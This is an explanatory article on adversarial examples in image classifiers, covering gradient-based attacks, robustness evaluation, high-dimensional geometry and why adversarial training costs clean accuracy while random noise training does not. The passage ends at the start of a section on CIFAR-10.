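# Why training on worst-case perturbations can lower clean accuracy when training on random noise mostly does not

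## Adversarial examples, random noise and the two ways of training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "frog" or "truck", to an image. Most current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are learned from labeled images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change computed to mislead an accurate network could make it return the wrong label, even when the change was too small for a person to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random changes did far less harm. On handwritten digits, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier was still right 51% of the time after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable. Computed changes of about 0.06 lowered accuracy to 0%.

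Noise augmentation adds random noise to the training images, while adversarial training adds to each image the small change that most increases the classifier's loss. Both keep the original labels. Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to fool, but it often lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which noise augmentation mostly does not do.

### Images, classifiers and losses

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset that much of this research uses, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The list defines a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, just as two numbers define a point on a map, and a slight change to the image moves the point slightly.

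For any point in this space, a classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. This divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the returned label changes. An adversarial example lies close to a correctly classified image but on the wrong side of the boundary.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the classifier is on a given image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

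For each number that the loss depends on, the gradient gives the slope, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. These numbers include the network's weights and the pixel values of the image. Training moves the weights against their slopes to lower the loss. An attacker who knows the network can instead raise the loss by holding the weights fixed and moving the pixels along their slopes. Backpropagation computes both sets of slopes, so attacking a network requires little beyond the methods used to train it.

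### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation, written δ, is a list of changes to add to an image, one per pixel value. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size an attacker may use in the chosen norm.

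Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every value in the image can move up or down by as much as 8, about 3% of the full range, so a value of 128 can end anywhere from 120 to 136. A budget of 4/255 allows half as much change.

Perturbation budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5 could move every value by a little over 2/255, or move a single value across half its range.

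The perturbation budget is meant to keep an image's correct label unchanged. People cannot label every altered image, so researchers assume that a point close enough to a labelled image has the same label. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called the contest within this budget a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, and warned that real attackers would not stay within such a budget. He preferred to define "adversarial example" more broadly, as any input designed to cause a mistake. The narrower definition, a small perturbation of a real image, is the relevant one for the accuracy loss.

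Four datasets recur in this literature:

| Dataset | Contents | Labels | Numbers per image | Usual budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits in grey | 10 | 784 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 5,000 training images per label | 10 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs, 500 training images per label | 100 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| ImageNet | larger photographs | 1,000 | depends on the resolution | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

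The MNIST budget is nearly a third of the full pixel range, but people can still read the digits after such a change because the images are almost pure black and white. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the digits apart.

### Three training objectives

Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L(θ, x, y) for the loss. Each method looks for the θ that makes a different quantity as small as possible:

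| Method | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | average over examples of L(θ, x, y) |
| Noise augmentation | average over examples of [ average over random δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |
| Adversarial training | average over examples of [ maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] |

The label y is the same in every row. Noise augmentation minimizes the average loss over perturbations, while adversarial training minimizes the maximum, and the two can be very different. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 possible perturbations of an image give a loss of 0.1 and the remaining one gives a loss of 4. The average is 0.104, so the high-loss perturbation would have little effect on noise augmentation. The maximum is 4, so adversarial training would use only that perturbation.

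Another difference is that random noise doesn't depend on the network. Its distribution, typically Gaussian or uniform between −ε and ε, stays the same throughout training. The worst-case perturbation depends on the current weights, so it changes as training updates them.

### One step of adversarial training

The maximum is the hard part, because nobody can try every perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap approximation, the fast gradient sign method:

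x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, not its steepness. The method therefore changes each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing one by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this single step would find the exact maximum within that budget.

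For a real network the slopes change along the way, and one long step can miss. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes several short steps and measures the slopes afresh before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this attack the core of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 brightness levels, started from a random point inside it, and took 7 PGD steps of size 2. For example, a pixel with value 100 might start at 103. If its slope stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack follows the gradient itself, not its signs, and the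 projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length fits the budget.

Finally, the training program treats the perturbed images as ordinary training images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. For the next batch, it computes new perturbations from scratch against the updated network. With 7 attack steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Noise augmentation adds only a draw of random numbers to that one pass.

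This procedure could fail to lower the maximum, because changing the weights may just move the worst perturbation somewhere else. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that if the loss is smooth and the maximum is found exactly, the slopes at the worst point give the right direction for lowering the maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence that the method works is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same image, it kept reaching nearly the same loss.

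In an early comparison on MNIST, training on random noise did little to protect a network against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of gradient-sign examples. A network trained with random noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained with uniform noise misclassified 90.4%. Their version of adversarial training, which used an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, reduced the error rate to 17.9%. But Goodfellow later acknowledged that attacks using more computation could still break a network trained against the single-step method, which is a large part of why PGD replaced that method.

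### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog, where no attacker picks the worst case.

Clean accuracy can be counted directly, but robust accuracy depends on all allowed perturbations, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. A better attack might find perturbations that this one missed, so the measured figure is an upper estimate and falls as attacks improve. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under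 the single-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Some estimates were much further off, and a common cause is a vanishing gradient. When a network assigns the correct label a probability extremely close to 1, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if the decision boundary is very near. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label, so a defence can look strong without moving the boundary.

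Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a fixed suite that needs no tuning for each new defence. It combines four attacks and counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself
- the same self-adjusting PGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, which deals with the rounding problem
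- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and keeps whichever random changes help

They ran it on 49 published models with no random component. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. The public CIFAR-10 model from the 2017 PGD work, which was adversarially trained, lost only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

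AutoAttack also gives upper estimates of robust accuracy. For one model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack found 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered that to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack more often. Still, a common test at fixed budgets makes models comparable, and the field has kept using AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) used AutoAttack results for all 186 adversarially trained models taken from the RobustBench leaderboards. On every leaderboard, these models had lower clean accuracy on average than comparable normally trained models.

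### Why the accuracy loss is puzzling

Training on altered copies of images normally helps a network classify new ones. Practitioners routinely shift images sideways or mirror them, because a mirrored frog is still a frog. Noise augmentation and adversarial training seem to fit the same pattern, since each adds copies whose labels are still right. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, in which the most confusing copies should also be the most instructive. Early results were consistent with this view. In the 2014 MNIST experiments, adversarial training reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

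A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so the adversarial loss on an image can never be smaller than the ordinary loss. It also can't be smaller than the average loss under random noise that stays within the budget. A network with an adversarial loss close to zero would therefore do well on both clean and noisy images. On CIFAR-10, however, networks do not get close to zero. The 2017 network failed under attack on more than half of the test images, so its adversarial loss was too high to guarantee more than very little about its performance on clean images.

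A loose guarantee allows clean accuracy to fall but does not explain why it falls. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added more images. With the full training set, the networks trained on worst-case perturbations labelled fewer ordinary images correctly than the networks trained without them, even though correctly labelled extra images ought to do no harm.

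## Why random noise rarely finds the directions that fool a classifier (1995–2016)

Engineers added random noise to training inputs long before anyone trained on adversarial examples. By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that this can help a neural network do better on new data. Bishop (1995) explained why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Small random noise acts like a penalty on steep slopes, so it favours functions whose output changes gently with the input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this penalty is usually far too weak to stop an attacker, even though a gentle function ought to resist every small perturbation, including those an attacker chooses.

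### Noise as a penalty on slopes

Suppose a network gives the output y for an input x, the correct output is t, and the loss is the squared error (y − t)². Now add to each input value an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, the output changes by roughly the sum of each random number times the slope in that coordinate, plus a smaller contribution from the function's curvature. Positive and negative changes are equally likely, so whatever is proportional to the noise itself cancels in the average. The terms with squared noise remain:

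average noisy loss ≈ (y − t)² + σ² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + σ² (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The second term penalises slopes. The third has no lower bound, which had made earlier versions of this formula awkward to use as a training objective. Bishop showed that the third term becomes negligible when data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough. The best output then differs from the average correct output at that input by only order σ², so the third term is of order σ⁴. Training with small noise therefore has the same solution as training without noise on the loss plus the slope penalty. Penalties of this kind are called Tikhonov regularization.

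For the cross-entropy loss with two classes, the penalty on the slope of the output probability y is multiplied by 1/(y(1 − y)). When the penalty is written in terms of the slope of the score from which the network computes y, the factor becomes y(1 − y), which is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99. Small noise therefore penalizes the score's slope only weakly around an image that the network already classifies with confidence.

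### The average and the maximum in a linear model

In a linear model, noise augmentation and adversarial training can be compared exactly, even when the noise is not small. The model's output is w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each of the d input values. The residual r is the output minus the correct value. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its input, so the squared loss becomes (r + w·δ)².

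For random noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, the average loss is

r² + σ²‖w‖₂²

where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. This is Bishop's formula again, since the slopes of a linear function are its weights and its curvature is zero.

For a linear model, the gradient-sign step finds the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε. All the products then push the output further from the correct value, and together they shift it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the loss becomes

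(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²

Take a model with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, a residual of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255:

| Perturbation | Shift in the output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Each value moves by +8/255 or −8/255 at random | typically 0.017 | 0.0103 on average |
| Each value moves by 8/255 in the worst direction | 0.964 | 1.13 |

The changes to individual pixels are equally large in the last two rows. Random changes mostly cancel one another, as in a random walk. Someone who takes 3,072 steps, each forwards or backwards at random, typically ends about 55 steps from the start, whereas always stepping forwards would take them 3,072 steps away.

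In general, random ±ε noise shifts the output by about ε‖w‖₂, and the worst perturbation shifts it by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio of the worst shift to the random one ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all weights have the same size. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The worst-case loss also contains a term proportional to ε, because the attacker chooses the sign of the shift, which is random under noise. The noise penalty is proportional to ε², so halving ε cuts it to a quarter but only halves the worst-case term.

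The two penalties also favour different weights. If all 3,072 inputs carry the same signal, a model can put a weight of 1 on one input or 1/3,072 on each and return the same output. Spreading the weight cuts the noise penalty by a factor of 3,072, because the noise in different pixels averages out. The sum of absolute weights is 1 either way, so an ℓ∞ attacker does equally well against both models. Noise augmentation can therefore reward a model for relying on many tiny contributions, which an attacker can shift all at once.

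### Random directions in many dimensions

With an ℓ2 budget, the gap no longer depends on how the weights are spread. The boundary of a linear classifier is flat, so the shortest path across it is perpendicular, along the weight vector. Only the component of a perturbation along that vector changes the input's distance from the boundary.

A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has only a small component along any fixed direction, including one that fools a classifier. The random direction can be written as a list of 3,072 numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squares average 1/3,072, so a typical entry is about 1/55, or 0.018. Any fixed direction can serve as the first coordinate axis, so the random direction's component along it is also typically about 0.018, which means an angle of about 89 degrees. In two dimensions, the typical component would be 0.71.

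A random unit vector in a high-dimensional space is extremely unlikely to have a large component along any fixed direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a bound on the area of a spherical cap, the part of a sphere that a flat cut slices off. In d dimensions, the chance of a component larger than τ is at most 2·exp(−τ²d/2). For 3,072 dimensions and a component of 0.1, which is still an angle of 84 degrees from the fixed direction, that chance is less than 1 in 2 million.

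Suppose a flat boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation of length 0.5 reaches the boundary if it points straight at it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the image's 3,072 pixel values has a length of about 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5, eleven times that of the perturbation. But the noise's component towards the boundary is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise crosses the boundary only if this component exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, and that happens about 3 times in 10 million.

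Random noise rarely pushes a training image across the classifier's boundary, even over a full training run. Two hundred passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 use 10 million noisy copies. If every image lay 0.5 from a flat boundary, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would push about three of those copies across it. The other copies still have some effect through the slope penalty, but almost none of them are inputs that the network gets wrong. Stronger noise pushes more copies across. The chance of crossing is 0.6% at a standard deviation of 0.2 and 16% at 0.5, but at 0.5 the noise has a length of about 28 and overwhelms the image.

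These probabilities depend only on the distance to the boundary divided by the size of the noise in each pixel value, not on the number of dimensions, d. But the same noise per pixel adds up to a longer perturbation in a larger image, and almost all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. As d grows, random noise therefore becomes less effective relative to a worst-case perturbation of the same length.

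An image can move away from the training distribution without fooling a classifier, so the direction of the change matters too. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, measured this movement with a model that estimates how probable an image is under the CIFAR-10 training distribution. Random changes of up to 8 brightness levels pushed images away from that distribution, but they did not hurt a classifier's accuracy the way chosen changes within the same limit did.

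### From flat boundaries to neural networks

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of the geometric argument for linear classifiers. For each image, they compared the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label with the greatest length at which random perturbations change it no more than a chosen share of the time. When that share is 1%, their bounds imply that the random perturbation can be between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d times as long as the shortest one, where d is the number of input dimensions.

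They then measured both lengths for two linear support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary. One separated the digits 4 and 5 in MNIST, and the other separated aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1 and drew 500 random perturbations at each length they tried. The flat-boundary calculation gives a more precise prediction than their bounds. A Gaussian number exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the ratio should be √d/2.33.

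| Task | Values per image | Shortest perturbation | Random perturbation (1% changed) | Ratio | √d/2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | 784 | 0.08 | 0.97 | about 12 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car | 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.94 | about 24 | 24 |

The random perturbations were nearly as long as the images themselves. Support vector machines with cubic polynomial boundaries had similar gaps, with 0.24 against 2.51 on the digits and 0.04 against 0.89 on the photographs.

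A toy task in the same work shows how images can lie so close to the decision boundary of a perfectly accurate classifier. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier cannot detect the line's orientation, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels. A uniform change in brightness, too faint to see, reverses its prediction. When the brightness difference is scaled so that this perturbation always has length 0.1, random noise on a 2,500-pixel image must be at least 15 times as long to have a 1% chance of reversing the prediction.

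Neural networks have curved boundaries, and even a slight curve could matter because a point must move far in a random direction to reach the boundary. If the nearest boundary point is at distance ρ in d dimensions, a typical random line meets a flat boundary only after a length of about √d·ρ. Over a sideways distance L, a surface that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from its flat tangent by about L²/(2R), which is dρ²/(2R) when L = √d·ρ. The flat calculation holds only if this departure is small compared with ρ, so R must be much larger than d·ρ.

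Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a precise version. They defined the curvature κ of the boundary between two classes as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at its most sharply bent point. They also covered a range of cases between random noise and a full attack. Pick m directions at random, and let an attacker combine them freely but use no others. With m = 1 the attacker can only move back and forth along one random line, and with m = d every perturbation is available. Their theorem requires

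κρ ≤ 0.2 · m/d

up to a constant that is close to 1 when m is in the hundreds. By the rough calculation above, this lets the boundary bend by about a tenth of ρ. The shortest successful perturbation among the m directions then has a length of about

√(d/m) · ρ

with high probability. The proven range runs from 0.875 to 1.45 times this value, again up to constants near 1 for large m.

The square root comes from the same geometry as before. Each direction contributes 1/d on average to the squared length of the unit vector that points straight at the boundary, so the part of that vector within the m chosen directions has length √(m/d). Each unit the attacker moves the image along that part brings it √(m/d) closer to the boundary. When m is 1% of d, that is a tenth of a unit, so the attacker needs a perturbation ten times the minimum length. The factor is only ten because the attacker can still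 choose the signs in the remaining 1% of dimensions so that their contributions add up. Noise within the same directions would have random signs, and most of its contributions would cancel.

Fawzi and colleagues checked this law on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and a fresh random set of directions for every image. LeNet is a small early network, while VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average length of the restricted perturbation as a multiple of the unrestricted one:

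| Network | m = d/4 | m = d/16 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, √(d/m) | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| LeNet on MNIST | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.5 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F on ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

The scatter was widest for MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight directions and luck plays a larger part.

For an ImageNet network, √d is about 400, so a perturbation ten times larger than the smallest worst-case one can still be hard to see, while random noise large enough to change the label would be obvious. In one demonstration, the attacker could add only faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, which gave about one available direction for every 228 dimensions. The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network's label changed.

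The evidence for flat boundaries is less direct, because nobody could compute κ for a network of this size. It comes from plots of two-dimensional slices through the boundary near random test images. The boundary was almost straight in these slices, except at corners where the regions of several classes meet. The theorem allows such corners because it treats each pair of classes separately. The curvature in one set of slices was low enough for the theorem to apply with m at 0.1% of d. The theorem requires a much flatter boundary for a single random direction, and for a CIFAR-10 image R would have to exceed 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d law may hold even when it is not met.

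### Noise in testing and in training

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, later measured how often random noise fools a network on images where a gradient attack succeeds. They trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes they studied in three small-image datasets, and also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks. For each correctly classified image, they followed the gradient of the loss in a straight line and recorded the shortest length, up to 5, at which the label changed. If the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long, and counted the image if any of them changed the label.

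| Test images | Values per image | Changed by the attack | Changed by noise, 2× as long | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

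The first three rows give medians over pairs of classes, and the noise columns count only images on which the attack had succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a tester who tried 2,000 noisy copies of every vulnerable image, using noise twice as long as a known attack, would find the weakness in about 1 in 600 of these images.

At ten times the length, noise changed labels more often than the flat-boundary calculation predicts. In 3,072 dimensions, such noise should cross the boundary about 1.5 times in 100 million draws, so 2,000 draws should almost never include a crossing. Yet at least one draw changed the label for 41% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. A likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per image and so overstated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half as long, the chance per draw would be about 0.3%, and 2,000 draws would nearly always include a crossing.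 Bends in the boundary could also contribute. Still, most draws usually failed to change the label. Of the 2,000 longest perturbations, 83 changed the label for one image of a cat and only 4 did for one image of an aeroplane.

The same team also trained CIFAR-10 networks with uniform noise on every pixel value. Averaging their test results over nine pairs of classes gives:

| Noise during training (pixel values run from 0 to 1) | Clean accuracy | Correctly classified images changed by the attack | Average length of the shortest successful attack |
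|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Up to ±0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| Up to ±0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Up to ±1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Training with noise of up to ±0.1, about 25 brightness levels, lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point and gave no protection. Noise large enough to cover the whole brightness range lowered accuracy by nine points, and the attack still succeeded on 90% of the images that the networks classified correctly. Successful attacks needed larger perturbations as the training noise increased, but Sutton and colleagues warned that this may be partly a selection effect. A less accurate network misclassifies many of the images closest to the boundary, and those images are left out of the average.

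### Rare among random draws, common among images

Most images have at least one adversarial example nearby, even though such examples are rare among random perturbations of a given image. In the worked example, everything beyond the flat boundary gets the other label, and that region is half of the space. Random noise misses it because the noise moves the image almost parallel to the boundary.

An adversarial example can also keep its wrong label under random noise. If the perturbation moves the image 0.5 past the boundary, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 will bring it back only 3 times in 10 million, the same chance as before. Sutton and colleagues call a classifier deterministically unstable at an image when some small perturbation changes the image's label, and probabilistically stable when a random perturbation almost never does. A network can have both properties at nearly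 every image it classifies correctly.

Their theory also includes a case where random noise does fool the classifier. Suppose two classes fill the two halves of a d-dimensional ball and meet at the flat boundary between them. A typical point's distance from the boundary then shrinks like 1/√d, and so does the component of fixed-length random noise perpendicular to the boundary. Noise therefore keeps changing labels at a steady rate however large d becomes. If there is a fixed gap between the classes, even a small one, the rate falls exponentially with d. A margin wide enough to make noise harmless can thus be much too narrow to stop an attacker. For a flat boundary, the error rate in Gaussian noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error, and later work tested this formula on real networks.

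The √d law relates two distances to the boundary, but it doesn't give the length of the shorter one or show whether that length also depends on dimension. The ImageNet networks in the test above were the least sensitive to noise and had by far the largest inputs, but they also differed from the others in design and task. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, better isolated the effect of input size by shrinking the same high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes. Across several kinds of network, including some built to be robust, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose. Forcing one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank at higher resolutions.

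It is still unclear why higher resolution helps the attacker. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume each class of images occupies in the input space shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Several proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions assume that each class spreads widely through that space, so they may not apply to real photographs. The researchers did not settle whether the cause is how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or the architecture of the networks.

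## The discovery that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy (2013–2018)

Szegedy and colleagues expected adversarial examples to be useful training data because they could be chosen to match the network's current mistakes, unlike the shifted and distorted copies that practitioners already used. They compared the idea to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice in which a model is trained further on the images it gets wrong. Early experiments on MNIST supported this expectation, but in later experiments on photographs, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images.

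### Lower error on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training set. The network's test error fell below 1.2%. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both are regularisers, which help stop a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data, and adversarial training seemed to be a better one. However, error fell only when the team also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, so the experiment provided little evidence about perturbing pixels alone.

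The fast gradient sign method let Goodfellow and colleagues test pixel perturbations with much less computation. Adversarial training first lowered their error from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits and could be chance. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. That was about as good as the best published result for networks that ignore how the pixels are arranged.

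Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random noise of the same size per pixel as the adversarial perturbations. These networks remained easy to fool, and their average confidence on adversarial examples was above 97%. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search through all the noisy copies of an image for the few that are hard to classify.

### The linearity argument

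Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as small, improbable "pockets" of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that small changes to many inputs add up in a linear model. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.25 in the worst direction shifts such a model's output by 196 times the average size of a weight. In their experiment, a linear classifier trained to tell 3s and 7s apart had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed this way.

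Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A one-step attack finds the exact worst-case perturbation only for a linear model, so its success against networks was evidence that they behave much like linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. On this view, the weakness came from how people trained networks, and nothing suggested that fixing it would lower accuracy.

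Their analysis of the linear case did contain a warning, though. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the model is right. The worst-case loss is then

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin))

where ‖w‖₁ is again the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 3. For an image with a margin of 10, the attack raises the loss from almost 0 to about 0.001, which hardly affects training. For an image with a margin of 2, it raises the loss from 0.13 to 1.31. Adversarial training therefore costs little when a model can separate the classes widely. When a model already struggles to fit its training data, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote, adversarial training will make the fit worse.

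### A small loss on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used adversarial training on ImageNet with Inception v3, a large image network of the time. Half the images in each batch were adversarial. The attack took one step towards the label the network gave the lowest probability. The maximum change to each pixel was drawn at random for each image, up to 16 brightness levels. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper version of the network.

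"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" explained the fall in clean accuracy on ImageNet by treating adversarial training as a regulariser. On a small dataset such as MNIST, the main danger is overfitting, so a regulariser lowers test error. But the best ImageNet models of 2016 still made many mistakes on their training images, so regularising them could raise training error by more than it narrowed the gap between training and test error.

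An appendix compares several kinds of training perturbation, including random noise, after 90,000 training steps. The last column gives accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 8 brightness levels:

| Perturbation used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| Random sign for each pixel | 76.5% | 35.0% |
| Random normal noise | 76.6% | 34.4% |
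| One step towards the least likely label | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 74.9% | 85.3% |

With 50,000 test images, each clean accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so training on random noise did not measurably lower clean accuracy. Training on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method lowered it by 1.9 points.

The 85.3% in the last row is misleading. It is higher than the same network's accuracy on clean images because the fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the resulting pattern is so regular that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. It disappeared when they used attacks that do not depend on the correct label, so they preferred the step towards the least likely label.

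Their networks were robust only to one-step attacks. Under a multi-step attack with a budget of 8 levels, the adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary one. Training on multi-step attacks gave no robustness either, and it lowered clean accuracy significantly. The networks that lost less than one point of clean accuracy therefore gained only very limited protection. Multi-step training first reached ImageNet with *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which used 53 machines and batches of 1,600 images.

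Later measurements on ImageNet also showed larger losses from one-step training. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.005. The clean accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

### A larger loss on CIFAR-10

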